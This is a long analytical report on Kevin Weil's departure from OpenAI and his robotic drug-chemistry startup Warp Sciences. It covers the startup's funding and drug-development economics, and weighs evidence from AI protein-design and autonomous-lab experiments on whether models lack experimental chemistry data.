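This is OpenAI's own explanation, and the later results mostly support it. In November, OpenAI published *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post by Nathaniel Craig, who leads the particle theory group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Craig was trying to define the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's general models, helped him turn his idea into a detailed proof. Craig was a visiting scientist at OpenAI, and Weil's unit had brought in academics in much the same way, so the practice continued after the unit ended.

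The October and November announcements are better evidence that the work continued than the unit distance result is, because they came six or seven months after the breakup. The unit distance result came only about a month after it, and some of the work behind that result may well have started while the unit still existed.

The science might still have gone better with the unit intact. General models improved enormously during 2026, at OpenAI and at its competitors, and better models would probably have produced many of these results however OpenAI was organized. If breaking up the unit did harm, it was probably to the everyday tools for working scientists. Weil thought few companies bothered to make these well, and a team busy training the next model has little reason to build them. Prism's closure suggests there was some harm, although Rosalind Workbench is a tool of this kind, but only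 for the life sciences.

### Did Weil leave to build a laboratory?

The idea that Weil left because he couldn't have a laboratory at OpenAI is an inference. Warp Sciences makes it attractive, since a software company would be unlikely to open a chemistry laboratory, but there is no report of Weil giving this reason or saying that he asked OpenAI for a laboratory. The Next Web went further in its account of the April exits, concluding that the people who built OpenAI "increasingly do not want to work there", but it quoted nothing from Weil to support this. His farewell post suggested otherwise, although people tend to be polite in farewell posts.

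He was interested in robotic laboratories before he left. As OpenAI's vice president for science, he told an audience of startup founders that future science would involve "reinforcement learning loops that go through the real world", according to a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever worked. He meant the same cycle of AI and robots that he described at Cisco's summit, except that here the model might also simulate an experiment before sending it to the robots.

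In the same talk he said that OpenAI was "not going to have all the ideas" and that there had never been more fertile ground for startups. Given what he did next, it sounds as if he was talking himself into leaving, though almost any guest would say the same to a room full of founders.

The first public signs of a company came in August, when Weil was trying to raise at least $150 million. Sunil reported that he was pitching it as a way to gather scientific data for AI models. Weil explained this more fully at Warp's launch in October, telling Bloomberg that AI was not yet changing this field as it had changed software and mathematics. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the field was "so much more experimentally driven" and that "the models need to see that data". That is his reason for starting Warp. He may also have had it in mind when he left OpenAI in April, but he didn't say so then.

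OpenAI was willing to work with robotic laboratories as long as someone else owned them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Jason Kelly, who founded the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, described a collaboration in which an OpenAI reasoning model with access to a robotic lab beat the state of the art. If Weil only wanted AI to plan experiments for robots, he could probably have kept doing that at OpenAI through partners. But buying the robots, hiring chemists and charging drugmakers to make molecules would have been a new line of business for OpenAI, at a time when it was closing products it had launched only months before.

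Most likely, OpenAI broke up the unit for its own reasons, and Weil, who already liked the idea of robotic laboratories, left to raise money for one. He might have stayed if he had kept his unit. The money may also have been a reason to leave, because investors were paying high prices for this kind of company. In July, another OpenAI researcher, Miles Wang, was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery startup with no name or product (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*).

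## Warp Sciences: its service, its backers and the time it could save

Warp's first service is to make and test analogs for other companies' drug programs. The customer finds the lead compound and takes the best analog into human trials.

People will do much of the chemistry at first. Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*, reports that Warp's scientists will start on customer projects while they develop and check the automation, and that robots will take over more of the work as the automation proves reliable. The chemists will wear cameras and sensor gloves to record what they do. The fully automated laboratory in the launch headlines is therefore still a goal, and Warp's early customers will buy something close to ordinary contract chemistry.

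### Molecules, programs and data

According to Ramesh, Warp's customers choose which molecules it makes and keep control of their drug programs, as at most CROs. Nobody has reported that Warp would get a royalty if one of those molecules became a medicine, so it would presumably earn only its fee, which it would also earn on the many programs that fail.

Who may use the data is much less clear. Warp wants to train better models on the data from each experiment, and Kumar says the aim is for those models to make the laboratories more capable in turn. Warp doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it trains on customers' results, whether customers can refuse, or whether a model trained on one drugmaker's project may be used on a rival's.

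The answer probably depends on the type of data. Film of a chemist's hands reveals little about a customer's molecule, while a record of which reactions worked reveals far more because it includes the starting materials and the product. Potency measurements are even more sensitive because they would show a competitor which changes to the molecule are worth making. CRO contracts often let the supplier keep general improvements to its own methods while the client owns everything about its compounds. Warp could work that way, but then its models would learn more about running reactions than about which molecules make good drugs.

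Stanciuc reported that Weil told Bloomberg some drugmakers worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors. A US contractor that trains AI on its clients' chemistry gives them a different reason to worry, and customers will certainly ask about it.

### The four founders

Weil is chief executive. DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, served in the White House as the first US chief data scientist and was a founding executive of the health insurer Devoted Health.

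Manohar Paluri, the chief technology officer, spent 14 years at Meta. He joined in 2012 as a researcher in computer vision, the use of software to interpret images, and became a vice president in 2024. He helped set up Meta's AI research laboratory, worked on systems that interpret photos and video, and later had a leadership role in the group behind Llama, Meta's family of language models. His background in video suits a company that plans to learn from film of chemists at work. Paluri announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta, a month after the first reports that Weil was raising money.

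Solomon Reisberg, the medicinal chemist among the founders, is Warp's chief scientific officer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (2026), a post on an investment blog. He has talked about small US CROs charging more than overseas ones, and Warp promises to match the overseas firms' quality without that markup.

The other three know far more about software and data than about chemistry. That may suit building the robots and the models, but the first customers will be paying for chemistry, so Warp will need to hire good chemists quickly.

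### The $215 million round

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round. The other investors include IVP, Mayfield, Lux Capital, Premji Invest and Menlo Ventures. Nexithon Technologies also lists Conviction and 01 Advisors. Dick Costolo, a co-founder of 01 Advisors, was Twitter's chief executive for most of Weil's time there.

Several technology executives invested their own money, including Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, Dylan Field of Figma and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. Friar's investment suggests that Weil left on decent terms with at least one senior colleague. It doesn't give OpenAI a stake, and there is no report that OpenAI invested.

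No drugmaker is among the named backers. An investment from a large drugmaker would have suggested that customers want the service, and no one outside the company has yet given any public sign of that demand.

Investors put in $215 million at a post-money valuation of $865 million, so they bought about a quarter of the company. Weil raised more than the $150 million minimum that Sunil had reported in August. He may also have beaten his target valuation of $750 million, but it isn't clear whether that target included the new money. If it didn't, he fell short, because the deal valued the company at $650 million before the investment.

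Either way, it's a very high price for a company with about 20 employees. Suppose an ordinary CRO is worth three times its yearly sales, and each of its chemists brings in $300,000 a year. (These are rough assumptions, and real figures vary a lot.) Warp would then need about $290 million in yearly sales, and nearly a thousand chemists, to justify $865 million. The investors are presumably betting that robots will let a much smaller staff do that much work, or that the data will become valuable in its own right.

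Nexithon Technologies says that without working robots, Warp is an expensive chemistry business with a software pitch. O'Shei similarly says that each time a synthesis fails or a vessel clogs, a person has to step in, and the profit on that job soon disappears.

If Warp grew to 150 people and each cost $400,000 a year, including laboratory space and chemicals, it would spend $60 million a year, and its cash could last about three and a half years without any sales. Buying robots, measuring instruments and AI chips would shorten that time.

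### What Warp had by December 2026

At launch, Warp had a staff of about 20 and had already bought robotic arms and AI chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, Warp's laboratory is in South San Francisco, where many biotech companies have their offices.

Warp had not named a customer in coverage through early November, and it does not seem to have named one since. It also does not seem to have published a price, a delivery time or any experimental results. That is normal for a company that has only just announced itself, and Warp may already have clients, because drugmakers often forbid their suppliers to name them. But there is no way yet to tell whether Warp is faster or cheaper than anyone else.

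A drugmaker comparing Warp with its present supplier would want to know at least these figures:

- the price of each analog, including the ones that turn out to be difficult
- the usual number of days from order to test result
- the share of ordered analogs that Warp delivers at the required purity

The last of these is easy to overlook. A laboratory can look very fast if it gives up on difficult molecules, which may be the ones the customer most needs. In the imagined project described earlier, a supplier that could swap rings but not alter the linker could not have helped in round three.

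### How long each stage of drug development takes

The value of faster synthesis depends on how much of a drug's development synthesis takes up. *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly, gives a widely used breakdown of drug development based on industry benchmarks and Lilly's own records.

| Stage | Length (years) | Chance of passing | Cost per program ($ million) | Cost per approved drug ($ million) |
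|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to first hits | 1.0 | 80% | 1 | 94 |
| Hits to lead | 1.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 166 |
| Lead optimization | 2.0 | 85% | 10 | 414 |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 | 69% | 5 | 150 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 15 | 273 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 40 | 319 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 150 | 314 |
| Regulators' review | 1.5 | 91% | 40 | 48 |

(A hit is a molecule that shows some effect on the target but isn't yet good enough to be a lead.)

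The stages add up to 13.5 years and about $1.8 billion. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives about 4%, so a company has to start roughly 24 programs to get one approved drug.

The last column is much larger than the one before it because it includes failed programs and the cost of waiting. For each approved drug, between 14 and 15 programs go through lead optimization, which at $10 million each comes to $146 million. That money is tied up for about ten years before the drug goes on sale, and Paul and colleagues charged 11% a year for that, which turns $146 million into $414 million.

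By this measure, lead optimization costs more per approved drug than any other stage, even Phase 3, which is a good reason to start a company that works on it.

The figures are old, and trials seem to have become slower and riskier since. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO and two data companies, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of Phase 1 to approval, compared with eight years in the Lilly table. It found that 7.9% of drugs that entered Phase 1 were approved, compared with about 12% in the table. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate in both.

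### An illustration: 500 analogs

The numbers in this example are invented. A team needs 500 analogs to get from its lead to a candidate. Its current supplier makes 10 a week, so the work takes 50 weeks. A laboratory that makes 25 a week would finish in 20 weeks, saving 30 weeks, or about 6% of a ten-year program. If the program takes 13.5 years, as in the Lilly table, the saving is about 4%.

Even faster synthesis adds surprisingly little:

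| Analogs per week | Weeks to make 500 | Weeks saved | Share of a ten-year program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 9% |
| No limit | 0 | 50 | 10% |

Synthesis took less than a year, so even a laboratory that made every analog instantly would save less than that. Increasing output from 10 analogs a week to 25 would provide most of the possible saving.

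凤凰网's *OpenAI前科学负责人创办Warp Sciences，融资2.15亿美元* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions robots that can run around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a chemist works about 40 of them, so in theory the same bench could do four times as much. In practice the gain would be smaller, since many reactions already stir overnight. The robots would help most with work that now waits for a person in the morning, such as purifying the product and setting up the next step.

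Onepot, one of Warp's competitors, has an AI model called Phil that plans how to make a molecule, and robots that carry out the plan. Customers can send in a structure or pick one from a library of 3.4 billion possible compounds, most of which nobody has ever made. Norrsken VC's *The new infrastructure for molecular creation* makes the bolder claim that early customers get new molecules six to ten times faster. That figure needs some caution, because Norrsken is an investor in Onepot and doesn't say what it was comparing with. But Onepot raised only $13 million in the round Norrsken joined, about a sixteenth of Warp's, so Warp will need to show what it can do with the extra money.

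#### Time between rounds

The example leaves out delays between batches, which could matter nearly as much as the speed of synthesis. Chemists order analogs in batches, so any such delay repeats in every round.

Suppose the team works through its 500 analogs in 20 rounds of 25, and each round includes a week for shipping samples between laboratories. A company that makes and tests the molecules in the same building would save those 20 weeks. With the 30 weeks saved by faster synthesis, the total is 50 weeks, about 10% of a ten-year program. Warp plans both to make and to test molecules, so it could avoid the shipping time. This doesn't require robots, so any other CRO with both kinds of laboratory on one site could do the same.

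The customer's own schedule accounts for some of the time between batches. If its chemists meet once a week to review results and choose the next batch, delivery on Tuesday instead of Friday may save no time.

#### What 30 weeks is worth

In the Lilly model, taking 30 weeks off lead optimization lowers the cost of an approved drug by about $27 million, or 1.5%, because the money already spent is tied up for less time. If Warp could cut the total cost of lead optimization by a fifth, the saving would be larger, about $83 million per approved drug, but synthesis is only part of that cost.

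The effect on sales could be much larger. A US patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and drugmakers often file while they are still optimizing the molecule. Any weeks they save after that become extra weeks of sales before cheap copies arrive. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, 30 extra weeks would add about $580 million in sales. Few drugs sell that much, and most programs never produce a drug, but the possible gain explains why drugmakers will pay to save time even when the saving looks trivial as a percentage.

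Small biotech companies have a more immediate reason to save time. One that spends $2 million a month would save about $14 million by choosing its candidate 30 weeks sooner, and might not have to raise more money first.

### Could faster synthesis reduce failures?

The best reply to the 6% figure is that a faster laboratory could be more useful for finding better molecules than for saving time. A team could spend the same 50 weeks and make 1,250 analogs instead of 500, and the best of 1,250 should be better than the best of 500. If better molecules fail less often in trials, the benefit could be far larger than that of finishing early.

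Based on the Lilly table, if the chance of passing Phase 2 rose from 34% to 40%, a company would need 15% fewer programs at every stage up to and including Phase 2 to get one approved drug. That would save about $210 million per approved drug, nearly eight times as much as cutting 30 weeks would.

But many drugs fail for reasons that no analog can fix. In *Phase II and phase III failures: 2013–2015* (2016), Richard Harrison looked at why companies had stopped drugs in those phases. Among the failures with a stated reason, 52% were because the drug didn't work well enough and 24% were because of safety. Some of the drugs that didn't work probably had a fixable fault, such as side effects that kept the dose too low. But if a drug's target has little to do with the disease, even a perfect molecule will fail.

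Some early evidence comes from drugs that AI helped to discover. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80% to 90% of them had passed Phase 1, far above the usual rate. In Phase 2, about 40% passed, which is close to normal. This is roughly what one would expect if better design improves the properties of the molecule, which Phase 1 mostly tests, but does less to improve the choice of target. The Phase 2 sample was very small, though, so a few more results could change that figure a lot.

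Warp also has less influence here than the argument suggests, because its customers choose the molecules. Warp can give a good team more attempts, but 1,250 may be hardly better than 500 if the team keeps making minor changes to the same part of the molecule, as teams sometimes do when those analogs are the easiest to make. More data might eventually let Warp's own models suggest which molecules to try, but that is not the service it is launching.

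### Rentosertib, a real timeline

Rentosertib is a small-molecule drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. The drug discovery company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Rentosertib is a useful case because the early stages of its development went very quickly.

- **2019 to February 2021.** Insilico goes from choosing the target to naming a candidate in about 18 months.
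- **Early 2022.** Phase 1 begins in healthy volunteers.
- **2023.** A small Phase 2 trial begins in China, eventually with 71 patients.
- **Autumn 2024.** Insilico announces the first results. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters in the amount of air they could breathe out, while those on the placebo lost 20.
- **9 September 2026.** The first patient in Phase 3 receives a dose.
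- **2029 or 2030.** This is when approval could come if all goes well, going by the three to four years that the lead investigator estimated in Insilico's September 2026 announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*.

In the Lilly table, getting from a target to a candidate takes four and a half years, so Insilico saved about three years, far more than the 30 weeks in the example. The whole program will still take 10 or 11 years even if nothing else goes wrong. About two years passed between the first Phase 2 results and the first Phase 3 patient, which is longer than Insilico needed to find the drug.

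Rentosertib could become the first AI-discovered drug to win approval. But it is only one drug, and Insilico naturally talks most about its successes.

Insilico has said that it typically makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per program before it reaches a candidate, because its AI rejects most of the weaker ideas on a computer. If Warp's customers get equally good at that, they will order fewer analogs. A team that needs 100 instead of 500 waits ten weeks at 10 a week and four weeks at 25 a week, so the faster laboratory saves it six weeks, not 30. To make up for the smaller orders, Warp would need drugmakers to start more programs, which they might well do if each one became cheaper.

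## Does AI lack experimental data? The evidence from laboratory tests

Weil argues that AI has changed software and mathematics but not drug chemistry because the models haven't seen enough experimental data. If he is right, better models alone won't transform drug chemistry, and a company with its own laboratory has an advantage over OpenAI. Even if he is wrong, Warp may still become a good contract research organization, though its investors paid for more than that.

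### The same view as at OpenAI?

The answer is mostly yes, with a condition. Weil knew about this problem before he left OpenAI. While there, he forecast that mathematics would change first and the laboratory sciences later, and he wanted robots to feed results back to the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), published on 5 February while he ran the science unit, opens with nearly the same contrast. In mathematics and physics, people can often judge an idea without touching the physical world, while in biology progress "runs through the lab".

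Weil retreated a little on timing. In January he expected AI to do for science in 2026 what it had done for software in 2025. By late October he was saying that this hadn't happened in drug chemistry, though he had never promised it for chemistry in particular.

The bigger change is in how he wants to use the laboratory. OpenAI's February page describes slow iteration as the bottleneck. The model proposes an experiment, the laboratory runs it, and the model proposes the next one, so the laboratory is used to check ideas. Warp also wants to train models on the results, which would let them carry lessons over to later projects. Evidence that a laboratory is useful for checking ideas doesn't show that its data are useful for training, because a model can use yesterday's results to plan today's experiment without being retrained.

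### The argument in five steps

Weil's public remarks on this are short. Spelled out, the argument probably goes like this:

1. AI models improve fastest where a computer can check their answers cheaply, as with code and proofs.
2. Chemistry produces few results, and produces them slowly.
3. The results that chemists publish leave out most of the failures.
4. A robotic laboratory could supply the missing results in bulk.
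5. A model trained on those results would make better predictions about molecules that nobody has made yet.

The last step matters most to Warp. If the first four steps are true but the fifth is false, Warp will own little more than a large collection of facts about other companies' molecules.

The first step is a fair description of how companies train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked quickly, and chemistry has far fewer of those. But a model might learn to reason on quickly checked problems and then apply that skill to ones that take longer to check, in which case it wouldn't need much chemistry data. The best evidence for this comes from proteins.

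### Protein designs by general models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports two sets of laboratory tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins. It worked out the small proteins' three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without using a specialist biology model. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

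According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of those 35 successes bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. A company interested in TrkA would therefore find the average much less useful.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist model for designing protein structures. The comparison is rough because the two tests shared only some targets, but it gives no sign that the general model had overtaken the specialist. Results were more mixed on MotifBench, a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a fixed piece of structure. OpenAI's best internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody has yet made those designs in a laboratory.

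The second set of tests was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked. The models wrote new sequences for the binding loops of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 still bound. For pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 still bound.

Anthropic had achieved a higher success rate in August by giving its Claude models the specialist tools. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out how an expert would run a design project but didn't specify which part of each target to aim for or what to build. Claude researched the targets, installed and ran open-source design programs, and delivered 30 ranked designs for each target. Two contract research organizations then made the designs without knowing which model had produced each one or how Claude had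 ranked it.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design. Among Claude's first choices, 49% bound. For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition. The rates from OpenAI and Anthropic aren't directly comparable because the targets and tests were different.

At first, these results seem to weaken Weil's argument. Claude, a general model, designed proteins that bound when it had good tools and a long set of instructions. Nobody had to build a new laboratory and retrain Claude on its output first.

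But the tools had been trained on experimental data. Laboratories have been depositing protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. It now holds well over 200,000 in a standard format, and the main structure-prediction and design programs were trained on the archive. GPT-6 had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about the same structures. Anthropic also benefited from data on failures. To choose a method for ranking Claude's designs, it used a public collection of 3,532 earlier designs, of which only 391 had bound. It needed the 3,141 that had not bound to measure how well a method separated good designs from bad ones.

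AI has done well on proteins, where biologists have been unusually good at sharing data for 50 years, and that is a strong point in Weil's favor. The founders of Chai Discovery, which makes models for drug design, have a similar view. In Sequoia Capital's *Chai Discovery’s Bitter Lesson*, they credit more data, larger models and more computing power with raising the success rate for new antibodies from under 0.1% to 16%. They changed all three, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from data.

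Binding is also only the first thing a medicine has to do. OpenAI hasn't yet tested whether its proteins avoid binding to other targets, stay stable or are safe. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* similarly describes BindCraft, another design program, as very effective but still dependent on extensive testing and a lot of judgment from its users.

### What is wrong with the chemistry data we have

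ChEMBL, a free database of small molecules and their effects on proteins, has more than 20 million measurements, mostly from published papers. Anyone can train a model on them. This much data seems to contradict the claim that chemistry produces few results.

But the measurements come from thousands of laboratories that work in different ways. In *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources Is a Source of Significant Noise* (2024), Greg Landrum and Sereina Riniker compared results in ChEMBL where two laboratories had measured the potency of the same molecule on the same target. With only basic cleaning of the data, the two results differed by more than a factor of ten in 27% of cases. In the imagined project described earlier, 90 nM was good enough for the chemists to continue with analog E, but they would have dropped it at 900 nM.

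Selecting data carefully reduces these differences but leaves much less to train on. A single laboratory that measured every molecule the same way would be an improvement, even if people did all the work by hand.

Jack Scannell, who studies why drug research has become so expensive, said in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that researchers have long used earlier generations of these computational tools, and that in many cases the data limit the results more than the algorithms do. He added that building new data is often slow, which supports the case for Warp but also suggests that its work could be slow.

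#### Missing failures

Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks complained on the Sequoia Capital podcast that scientists see only a condensed version of one another's work, a year or two late. A failed experiment in one laboratory might have answered a question in another, but nobody there hears about it.

There is good evidence that this harms AI models. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Wiktor Beker and colleagues (2022) collected more than 10,000 published examples of the Suzuki coupling, a reaction drug chemists use constantly to join two rings. They trained several kinds of model to choose the best solvent and base for a new pair of rings. None did significantly better than guessing whatever chemists used most often. The models had learned chemists' habits from the published record, and a solvent can be popular just because it is readily available.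 Beker and colleagues thought the lack of failed reactions in the data was probably part of the problem.

An older experiment shows how data from failed experiments can help. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on old laboratory notebooks that included failed attempts to grow crystals. In tests with new ingredients, the model's suggested conditions produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The gain was modest and the study involved crystals, not medicines, but the training data already existed.

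Large drugmakers also have notebooks recording decades of failed experiments, and can train models on them without Warp's help. Smaller companies can't, because the drugmakers keep the data private. This gives Warp something to offer biotech companies, but the large drugmakers, which have the most work to send out, have the least need for its models.

### GPT-5 and the automated laboratories

Two experiments from Weil's time at OpenAI show what a model can do when it is given laboratory results as they come in. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* described work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, on cloning, which here means joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria that copy them. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard protocol, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more.

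The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. GPT-5's most original idea was to add two proteins that help loose ends of DNA pair up, but most of the gain came from a simpler change, concentrating the bacteria before mixing in the DNA. The work needed rounds of testing but no large new dataset.

The second experiment was much larger. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo to make a protein cheaply without living cells. In this method, technicians break bacteria open, keep the protein-making machinery as an extract, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so it's hard to find a good recipe by reasoning alone.

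GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each plate holding 78 recipes in four copies plus controls. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much of a glowing green protein each well had made. GPT-5 then received the measurements in a file and designed the next round. Over six rounds and six months, the system tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by a group at Stanford. The yield rose by 27%.

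In the first three rounds, which are the most relevant to Weil's argument, GPT-5 tested about 12,700 recipes and improved steadily but didn't beat Stanford's result. Before the fourth round, the team gave it internet access, a computer, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the Stanford paper. They also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. Performance then jumped, and many recipes beat Stanford's result for reactions in small plates.

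The team changed all this at once, so it's impossible to tell how much each part helped. But thousands of new results weren't enough on their own to set a record, and reading other scientists' earlier findings may have helped just as much.

Even without the Stanford paper, GPT-5 had identified one group of ingredients, the ready-made building blocks of RNA, as the source of much of the cost. It suggested cheaper substitutes, several of which turned out to be central to Stanford's own savings. That favors the view that a general model already contains a lot of useful chemistry.

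#### How much of the saving was GPT-5's?

The 40% figure is based on a comparison with the $698 Stanford published, not on running both recipes side by side with the same extract. Ginkgo's staff had improved their extract along the way, which may explain some of the higher yield.

Some of the saving probably also came from a human decision to use less extract and DNA, which account for more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe. All the best new recipes used 25% extract instead of 30%, and 5 nM of DNA instead of 8.7. Smith and colleagues list those amounts as the standard for all their reactions, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose them. At the paper's prices, this change alone would provide about half the total saving, cutting the cost to roughly $560 a gram, if the yield stayed the same. But using less extract would normally reduce the yield, and GPT-5's recipes raised it.

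It also isn't clear that the job needed a language model. Researchers have for years used simpler machine learning programs to improve such recipes, and Smith and colleagues don't report giving one the same robots and 36,000 attempts. Kelly said that what let GPT-5 break through "wasn't that it was so smart" but that it could run experiments. He may well be right, though he sells robotic laboratories and so has a reason to credit them.

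The recipes didn't work equally well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six were visible with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledged this and the need for people to prepare ingredients and improve the protocols. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant.

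Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a robotic laboratory can supply results in bulk. Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed in the main rounds had serious errors. In one, it got a unit conversion wrong and filled every well with only two sugars. But mixing liquids in a plate is much easier to automate than making a new drug molecule.

The experiment doesn't test whether training a model on such data would help. GPT-5 used the results to plan further experiments, but the paper describes no retraining between rounds. Smith and colleagues think the robots produced enough data for reinforcement learning.

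### General models and small molecules

Warp will make small molecules, and there is less evidence about them. OpenAI's November work included one relevant test, on docking, which means predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 got 93% right, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialist model. The result is impressive for a general model, and it needed no data from a laboratory like Warp's.

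One reason for caution is OpenAI's warning that the models may have remembered some of its benchmark answers from training. Another is that docking predicts where a molecule sits in a protein's pocket, not how strongly it binds. In the imagined project, a good docking program might have found a hollow in the pocket beside the ring's middle corner and suggested analog B. It wouldn't have shown that B would score 150 nM, or that liver enzymes would destroy it within minutes.

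In OpenAI's own tests, its drug-discovery model, GPT-Rosalind, also beat the company's earlier general models in chemistry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The results suggest that companies can still improve their models' chemistry without building a laboratory, but they don't show how much the improvement would help a chemist choose the next analog.

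A better test of what training data can do comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI research laboratory. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Siddharth Narayanan and colleagues trained a fairly small general model on 640,730 chemistry problems built from experimental results. The problems included designing molecules that dissolve well and predicting reaction products. The trained model, called ether0, beat the much larger frontier models of early 2025 at designing molecules, though today's models would be harder to beat.

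This supports Weil, since a small model trained on experimental data did better than large ones without that training. But the data already existed, and Ether0 learned from fewer examples than specialist chemistry models need. If general models keep getting better at learning from small amounts of data, Warp's collection will be less of an advantage, because a competitor could get the same result with much less data.

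### Would one customer's data help another?

Nexithon Technologies raises the most serious problem for Warp's plan, which is that every customer's molecules are different, so what a model learns from one program may not apply to the next. Nexithon says the data would become useful across customers only once it covered many programs and many types of reaction.

The largest test of this idea was MELLODDY, in which ten drugmakers, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, trained models together. Each company kept its data on its own systems and shared only what its models had learned. The project covered more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023).

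Sharing improved on the models each company could train alone by only a few percent on average. The gains were clearly larger for safety tests and for how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug than for potency on particular targets.

That pattern makes sense because every team's drugs have to pass through the liver. In the imagined project, the chemists found that liver enzymes were attacking the methoxy group and that two fluorines slowed this down, which would help many other teams. They also found a hollow in one enzyme's pocket, but only teams working on that enzyme could use this. Warp's models would therefore probably learn more from its stability tests and its records of which reactions worked than from its potency measurements. This is convenient for Warp, because customers would be least willing to let it share potency measurements.

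The size of the gain is less encouraging. If Warp made and tested 1,000 analogs a week, far more than its present staff could manage by hand, it would need around 400 years to cover as many molecules as MELLODDY did. Warp's data should be better, since one laboratory would measure everything in the same way and keep the failures, but it would have to be enormously better to make up for the difference in quantity within a few years.

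#### Who chooses the molecules

In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 could test whatever it was most uncertain about. At Warp, customers choose the molecules. They will order the ones most likely to become drugs, which may teach a model very little. For example, a model learns less from fifty similar analogs that all work than from ten very different ones, half of which fail.

Warp could fund some experiments itself, choosing reactions that are informative and use cheap ingredients. These would take robot time away from paid work, but Warp has plenty of cash, and this would probably be a sensible use of some of it.

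Even well-planned data can give a misleading impression of what a model has learned. For *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Derek Ahneman and colleagues used robots to run 4,608 combinations of ingredients for one important reaction. A model trained on some of the results predicted the rest very accurately. Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser then replaced the chemical descriptions of the ingredients with random numbers, and the model did nearly as well. It could score highly just by learning which ingredients usually gave good results in that set. The original team replied that real chemical descriptions did better than random numbers when the model was tested on ingredients it hadn't seen before.

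Warp's customers will bring new ingredients and new molecules. To test whether its data help with them, Warp could set aside one customer's entire program. It would train one model on public data and another on public data plus the results from all its other programs, then compare how well the two predicted the results it had set aside. This would require several customers willing to let Warp use their data.

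## Teaching robots to do a chemist's work

Warp can't collect experimental data in bulk until machines do most of its chemistry. It plans to train those machines on recordings of its own chemists.

### Warp's method

Warp will train its own AI models on video from its chemists' cameras and pressure readings from their gloves, Stanciuc reported. According to Nexithon Technologies, Warp will first use the recordings to teach robots specific laboratory tasks. The robots will then take over more of the synthesis and testing, while people handle the exceptions.

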